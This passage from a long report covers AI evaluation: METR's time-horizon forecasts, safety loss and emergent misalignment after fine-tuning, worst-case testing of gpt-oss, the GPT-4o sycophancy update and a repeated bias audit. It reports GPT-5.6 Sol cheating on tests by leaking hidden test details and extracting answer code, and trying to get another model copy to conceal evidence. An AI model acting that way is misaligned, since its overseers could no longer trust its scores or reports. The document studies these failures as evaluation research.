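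That is only modest support for the method, because a bound at the 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40, and one that was far too cautious would hold even more often. Showing that the method is well calibrated would take many forecasts, preferably for different developers and periods, and METR had been making such projections for only about eight months.

The result also provides little evidence about the most capable models OpenAI had at the time. GPT-5.5 came out in April, within the six months, and METR's forecast was also meant to cover unreleased models. METR says it skips some models because of limited capacity, so the missing figure for GPT-5.5 does not suggest that the model exceeded the bound.

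Other companies' models came closer to it. The article on GPT-5.4 gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the dashboard on 8 May, reached at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Neither result contradicts the forecast, which was about OpenAI. But anyone who applied METR's conclusion to the whole industry would have had much less margin than METR intended, and possibly none.

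### GPT-5.6 Sol: a score that depends on cheating

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

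METR reported three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could also have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

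The treatment of cheating raised the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of at least 24. It had mattered much less for earlier models, raising the estimate by a factor of 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 2.3 for GPT-5.4.

More frequent cheating is one reason, but the formula for the curve also makes the estimate very sensitive when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks. Rearranging it gives

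> h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, and β is 0.82 as before. These are the horizons for different success rates on those tasks:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 86 hours |
| 90% | 232 hours |

The last two horizons are far longer than any task in this example. With only a few long tasks, rescoring a handful of runs could move a model from one row to another. METR now warns on its dashboard that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

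The 20-hour ceiling of November is therefore above the range that METR can measure well, even with the newer tasks. With the older tasks, no combination of the results METR had seen would have produced a score of 20 hours. METR had calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best real agent on every task would score about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol appeared about five weeks after METR's six-month forecast ended. With the 60-day allowance that METR had used, OpenAI could have had an equally capable model in late April, when the forecast still applied. The estimate of 11.3 hours is below the converted bound of 17 to 21 hours, but the other two estimates are far above it. METR's data can't show whether the forecast held for OpenAI's unreleased models.

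### The conclusion that METR still drew

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

This may well be right, and the other benchmarks are real evidence. But in June, METR used the trend to judge a model that it could not measure reliably, whereas in November, a measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had supported the claim that OpenAI's models were on trend. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been a large break from the trend, this part of the argument could not have revealed it.

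The cheating itself also somewhat reassured METR. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR said an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

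### When a forecast can stand in for a test

Unlike many medical validation studies, METR's November claim had a time limit, an upper bound and a list of conditions, so a reader in June 2026 could tell that it had expired. It also left a wide margin above the measured result. For a quantity that changes smoothly, this is a sensible way to learn something about models that nobody can test yet.

It is an assumption that the trend will stay smooth, though, and its speed was already uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated the doubling time from models released since 2023 at 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. Using only models released since 2024, the estimates were 109 and 89 days, respectively. Over six months, a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by 2.2, and one of 89 days by 4.1. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that time horizons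 grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, whereas doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by 2.4.

METR's forecast left room for this by using a high percentile, but a bootstrap only reflects variation in the data METR already had, so it can't estimate the probability of a new training method that works much better than earlier ones. OpenAI would probably know about such a method long before METR did, so a forecast of this kind depends on the developer reporting a break in the trend when it happens, as well as answering questions at the start. METR said it hoped to set up a way to catch such breaks early.

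Measurement may be the harder problem. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already succeed on almost all of them. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, expects making longer tasks to become exponentially harder, and notes that most real work of 16 hours or more isn't fully self-contained.

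METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models with the new tasks, partly because some older models were no longer available. Without them, METR can't recalculate the whole trend on one consistent scale, and every forecast depends on that trend.

METR still evaluates single models, and lists an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, made in partnership with the company and dated 22 September 2026. But METR now considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misaligned AI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Repeated assessments with access to a company's internal models would reduce the need to guess what the company has built since its last public release.

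## Fine-tuning a model after its safety tests

METR's forecast was about models that OpenAI might build, but many companies fine-tune a model that somebody else has built and tested, for purposes such as answering patients' questions. Experiments since 2023 show that the original safety results often no longer apply after fine-tuning, though companies may assume they do because they have only taught the model a new task. The size of the change in safety varies enormously.

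### Ordinary training data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that developers commonly used to make models more helpful. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 then rated the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. These are the shares of requests that got a reply with the worst rating:

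| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The team trained each model on the data only once and followed Meta's official settings for Llama. Safety consistently declined more for some kinds of request, including malware and fraud, than for others, so a test covering only a few categories could have missed much of the change.

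Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped somewhat. With 500 examples, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. With 1,000 examples, it was 22.1%.

### Why learning one task can undo another

A safety test samples the behaviour of one particular set of weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. Its objective, as Qi and colleagues write it, is to choose the change Δ that maximises

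> the sum of log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δ) over all training examples i

where θ is the original weights and p is the probability that the model gives the desired answer aᵢ to the user's message uᵢ, under the general instructions sᵢ.

Fine-tuning scores a model only on the training examples. If those are all recipes, two versions that are equally good at recipes will get the same score, even if one refuses every request for help with fraud and the other refuses none. The bound on updated models given earlier still holds, but to use it for safety, the developer has to compare the two versions on harmful requests, which the recipe data don't contain.

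This explains why refusals can change, but not why they so often get worse. The size of the change to the weights does not seem to be a sufficient explanation. *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a study of multilingual models, compared an ordinary fine-tune with two random changes of the same size. The fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 percentage points, while one random change raised it by 0.3 points and the other lowered it by 0.3. A different fine-tune, on news summaries, clearly improved the summaries but still raised the Korean rate by 4.5 points. A developer who checks only the new task could therefore judge the fine-tune a success and miss the loss of safety.

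*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still represents safety internally, but that representation leads to a refusal less reliably.

Developers have tried to prevent this by restricting fine-tuning to changes that don't affect safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues mathematically that training can start with such changes and still go on to alter the weights that matter for safety. Under its assumptions, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would multiply it by 16. Test scores don't reliably follow this pattern, at least over longer training. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the data did not necessarily make replies more harmful, probably because the overtrained model gave worse answers in general.

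### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis or suggested violence as a way to make quick money, even in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

They also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither seemed to cause broad misalignment. The second result suggested that the insecure code did harm only when it implied bad intentions.

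How often the effect appears depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each one twice. They scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10 and compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. Only two open models were significantly worse both times, and three more were worse once:

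| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 points worse | 4.42 points worse |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect was larger in larger models, mainly because of those above 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

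> (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now always misbehaves. The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed near zero.

The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so part of its score may reflect that broader decline. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it did not change an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers. A company that fine-tuned the same model differently might get a less reassuring result.

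Domingues and colleagues also found that the usual test, the eight original questions, can miss changes in a model. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0% misaligned answers on those questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

### Causes and repairs

Training data other than code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, and none of the matching sets of correct advice did.

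Wang and colleagues then looked for patterns of internal activity that had become stronger. One, which they called the "toxic persona", was normally active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that becoming more like a malicious one is one way to get better at giving bad advice, but the model also picks up the rest of that character's behaviour.

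In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination. Domingues and colleagues still call the cause contested, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can sometimes be reversed or avoided. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment from insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, they could have stopped training before it did and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping early never avoided this while keeping that much of the learning.

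Some quick repairs may also fix less than they appear to. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples appeared to fix the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the team made the lengths similar.

A more serious problem for auditors is that a repaired model can pass the standard test and still misbehave elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20%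 of the mixture was insecure code.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, and the rest were good recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Retraining GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations after it had been trained on the insecure code worked much better. Misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the coding format as without it, but the rate was only 0.41%.

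Dubiński and colleagues also found hidden misalignment in one of the original controls, a model trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes. GPT-4.1 trained this way did well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

An auditor who doesn't know what is in the fine-tuning data is unlikely to guess that fish matter. Looking inside the model may help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the ordinary test still showed no misalignment.

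### Models fine-tuned for medicine

The data in those experiments were deliberately bad. Companies that fine-tune a model for medicine presumably try to use good data, but *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that some answers in existing medical training sets conflict with patient safety.

Medical fine-tuning can greatly weaken a model's refusals while barely changing its medical scores. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A repair that adjusted the weights directly raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. In a separate run, a stronger version of the same repair reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%, so a repaired model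 also needs testing.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, used 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as overdoses and covert poisoning. Four models from the Llama 3.1 family gave very different results:

| Model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat model | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% |
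| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% |

The second model was nearly as safe as Meta's, although 4.8% still means about 35 more unsafe answers. On these questions, a hospital that chose Aloe-Beta or UltraMedical over Meta's chat model would get a much less safe model.

However, the ranking depends on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) examined models that give instructions to a robot caring for patients. UltraMedical was consistently safer than the model it was compared with, while Aloe and two other medical models were less safe. Overall, medical fine-tuning did not significantly improve safety. A hospital therefore can't treat a medical model's good result on one kind of task as evidence about another.

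Two studies found that medical versions of Qwen models scored lower on safety than the originals. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, medical fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 and the larger model's from 6.40 to 4.85. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, including how it handled contradictions.

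Even a careful comparison may not show how safe the next fine-tuned version will be. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B twice with the same data and settings, and it became significantly misaligned in only one run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) therefore recommends fine-tuning and testing a model several times, across the settings users can choose, before estimating how safe its fine-tuned versions are.

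### Testing the worst version anyone could make

An assessor may not need to test every fine-tuned version. If the most dangerous version that anyone could feasibly make is acceptable, so are all the others. OpenAI used this argument before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Because anyone can download and change such a model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a proper risk assessment must include feasible modifications.

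For the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an opponent with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. For biology, High means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on four further tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, the extra training made no clear difference, and gpt-oss stayed below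 o3. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either area.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and within a narrow scope. Its suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table lists eight. The adopted recommendations included further checks on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

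METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published its criteria for High, though OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold, so a model roughly as capable as o3 may not have much of a safety margin, and outsiders can't check how large it is.

There is also a logical gap in any test of this kind:

> best result the testers achieve ≤ best result anyone could achieve with the same budget

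The safety claim is about the most dangerous capabilities anyone could give the model by fine-tuning it, but the testers measure only the capabilities their own fine-tuning produced. OpenAI's experience in training models makes it plausible that the two are close. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple, and that restoring the biology texts they had filtered out of the original training might have raised the scores further. They also tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which had similar abilities to the released one.

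The assumed budget also limits what the tests can show. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider people with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to build on. Better training methods could also let people achieve more with the same budget in later years, when OpenAI will no longer be able to recall the weights. METR's forecast for OpenAI's models covered six months, but people can modify gpt-oss indefinitely.

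Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and concluded that it added little to the existing risk. They warn against relying on this comparison alone, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level. Small losses can build up in the same way under a medical change plan.

Worst-case testing is better suited to capabilities than to behaviour. Even expert training raised gpt-oss's scores only to a limited extent, so the result helps bound what the model could be trained to do. The approach gives no useful bound for refusals, because anyone with the weights can deliberately produce a version that refuses almost nothing.

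A company that fine-tunes gpt-oss to advise patients can therefore take some reassurance from OpenAI's tests that its version won't be much better at helping to make biological weapons, but those tests don't show whether it will give safe advice on drug doses. The company has to test that itself, even if its fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the threshold at which EU law treats those who modify a general-purpose model as providers.

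## Models changed by their provider: the GPT-4o update and a bias audit repeated after a year

A company that fine-tunes a model knows that it has changed the model. Many companies instead send requests to a model that a provider runs, and the provider can alter or replace that model while the customer's software keeps requesting it by the same name.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) were apparently the first to measure how a model's behaviour changed after its provider updated it. According to Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), they queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. By contrast, when Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 for 18 biases in managerial decisions, its responses were largely consistent between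 an early and a late version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. The update of 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

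For an update like this, OpenAI has the model write replies to prompts, scores the replies on several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In April, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores two replies on the main signal and on user feedback:

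| | Main signal | User feedback | Total, weighted 90:10 | Total, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours honesty under the original weighting of the two signals but favours flattery when user feedback gets more weight, even though nobody has changed how either signal scores a reply.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread.

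OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation: the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Neither account includes figures for how much more the new version flattered people, or an experiment that separates the effects of the different changes.

### Why the tests missed it

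OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally gave good results, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, so they were not designed to catch a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

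OpenAI staff also tested the model by talking to it. Some of these expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The test results were good, so OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague unease. It later described this as the wrong call.

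The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. A model trained to get approval will probably get it in a test too, whether or not its replies are good for people.

Repeating the same tests more often would not have helped either, because they did not measure the fault. An old test can show that a new version still does well on what the test covers, but an update can introduce a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for.

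After releasing the update, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release.

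OpenAI also promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to list their known limitations. It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it had included too little about the changes in its release notes. Fuller disclosure would help an outside auditor who had assessed GPT-4o a month earlier to judge whether that assessment still applied.

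Some changes to a model appear only in averages, unlike flattery, which is easy to see in a single conversation. If a model begins to recommend slightly less money for one group of people than for another, no individual user is likely to notice.

### One pitch and 216 founders

Facchini looked for changes of that kind by repeating a bias audit over 13 months. In each request, Facchini told a model that it was an experienced venture capitalist and asked whether to invest in a start-up with a prototype AI tool for learning languages, and if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied between pitches.

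The audit used 36 names, three female and three male for each of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each name appeared with each of six universities, which made 216 founders. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini asked about each founder 25 times, so a full run took 5,400 requests.

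| Date | Models | Pitches | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |

Facchini mainly tracked the advantage that models gave to founders from elite universities. This advantage was useful to track because it was large and all the models had it, which made it easier to tell a real change from noise. Facchini doesn't claim that it is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and a fund might have economic reasons to value it.

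By September 2026, Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Of the original four models, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its name. The date in that name identifies a pinned version, which a provider offers so that customers can keep using the same model.

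### What changed under the same name

Facchini reports differences between founders as Cohen's d, which for universities is

> d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for other founders) / standard deviation of the amounts

The effect size d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the amounts vary. This puts the gap on a common scale, where 0.2 is by convention a small effect. In September 2025, gpt-4.1 offered elite founders €16,950 more on average, and d was 0.47. If the amounts in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite founder would get more than a randomly chosen other founder 63% of the time. A year later, the gap was €12,966 and d was 0.37, which lowers that figure to 60% under the same assumption.

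The audit measured nine such effects:

| Effect (d) | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name* | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name* | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name* | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name* | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name* | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China† | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
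| University in Britain† | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

\* Compared with a White American name. † Compared with a university in the United States.

Taken together, the nine effects differed significantly between the two Septembers (F(9, 35) = 3.29, p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a joint difference at least this large would occur about once in 200 comparisons.

It is much harder to say which effects changed. A run has 5,400 requests but only 36 names, and answers about the same name are not independent evidence about names in general. Facchini's stricter tests therefore used the name as the unit of analysis. They also applied the Holm correction, which accounts for the number of tests by multiplying the smallest of the nine p-values by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. The correction raised the p-value for French names from 0.015 to 0.131 and the one for elite universities from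 0.084 to 0.585, and no individual change was statistically significant after it.

The stricter test is probably too strict for universities, because every name appeared with both elite and non-elite universities. When Facchini treated each request as a separate observation, the fall in the elite advantage was significant even after correction (p = 0.029). In an exploratory analysis, almost all of the fall came from the American pair, where Harvard's advantage over Utah dropped from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps in the British and Chinese pairs hardly changed.

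Facchini could rule out a change of 0.20 or more in five of the 2025 effects, including those for elite universities and female founders. An auditor who had certified in 2025 that the elite advantage was within 0.20 of 0.47 would still have been right a year later, but not one who had certified the 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.52.

The cause of the change is unknown. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so their wording was not responsible. OpenAI could have changed how it ran the model or served a different model under the same name, but Facchini could not tell from the answers which had happened.

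The records from 2025 are also incomplete. Facchini's software did not save the model name the provider returned with each answer, so the evidence that gpt-4.1 produced those answers is the code used to request them. Billing records support the identity of the other three models, but OpenAI's billing records no longer went back that far. Facchini also worked out the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the data from both Septembers, so the p-value of 0.005 is weaker evidence than it would be for a prediction made in advance.

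### The same models five weeks later

A difference between two runs a year apart means little without knowing how much two runs normally differ. Facchini therefore repeated the September 2026 runs in October. These are the elite advantages for the five models that kept their names:

| Model | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 |
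| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

None of the nine effects changed significantly for the first three models. For gpt-4.1, the elite advantage changed by 0.10 over the year but by only 0.01 in five weeks, so the yearly change is less likely to be ordinary variation. For female, Latinx and Kurdish founders, the five-week changes were about as large as the yearly ones or not much smaller, so those yearly changes may be noise.

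Claude Fable 5.1 changed, even by the strict test (p = 0.009). The gap between elite and other founders grew by €34,421, to nearly double its September size. The model name returned with the answers was the same in both runs, and Facchini had not altered the software or settings. Something unusual may have happened on Anthropic's servers during the October run, since the first fifth of the requests took 48 minutes and the rest took 18. With one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether the change was lasting.

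GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage halved, but the model was also unstable within a single run. In September, d rose from 0.27 in the first half of the run to 0.42 in the second. Facchini interprets this as instability, not drift. For such a model, even an audit from the same morning may give a poor estimate of the effect size.

### When a successor takes over

Facchini also compared the four models from 2025 with the ones their providers offered a year later. All four successors differed significantly from the originals when Facchini tested the nine effects together. These are the results for elite universities:

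| Provider | Original: gap | Original: d | Successor: gap | Successor: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | 0.37 | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | 0.42 | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | 0.24 | €75,055 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | 0.23 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

The gap in euros and d can move in opposite directions when a model is replaced. Mistral's gap shrank by about €4,400, but d more than doubled because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled, while d fell slightly. An audit that reports only one measure could make a replacement look better or worse than the other measure would.

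Only the change in DeepSeek's elite advantage remained statistically significant after the strictest correction. The old model funded 62.3% of elite founders and 55.5% of the others, while the new model funded 90.7% and 57.2%. Among funded founders, however, the elite advantage in the amount received fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the gap had narrowed.

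Only the two OpenAI models ran on the same day. The other comparisons combine the effect of a new model with whatever else changed during the year. A customer who moves to the successor is affected by both, but these comparisons can't show how much of the difference comes from the model itself.

### A property of the class, evidence about one model

The effects changed in size but not in direction. Elite founders did better in all 16 runs that used the language-learning pitch, and so did female founders. The runs include repeats, but they cover ten models from five providers.

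In October, Facchini also tried five other pitches, for businesses such as bookkeeping software and second-hand children's clothes. The elite advantage was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of the other models, the largest effect across pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest, whereas gpt-4.1's effect had changed by a factor of 1.3 over a year. Facchini always ran the pitches in the same order, so the time of day could explain some of the variation between them. Even so, moving an audited tool to another industry might change its bias more than leaving it in use for a year.

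Facchini uses these results to distinguish a property shared by a class of models from evidence about one model in that class. If many models favour elite universities because they learned from similar text, a replacement model will probably have the same bias, but the audit's figures will not apply to it because they describe one model on one date. Facchini calls a change in how a provider runs the same model "version drift" and the replacement or removal of a model "product drift", either of which can make the figures out of date. A customer can mostly avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers, since nobody else can change it.

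One proposed remedy is to audit the whole class. The prediction interval used earlier for hospitals suggests what such an audit could certify. Across the ten models' first runs, d averages 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the 95% prediction interval for a new model is 0.04 to 0.91. An auditor could be fairly confident that the next model will favour elite founders on this pitch, but could say almost nothing about how strongly. Models from the same provider also resemble each other, which probably makes the true interval wider.

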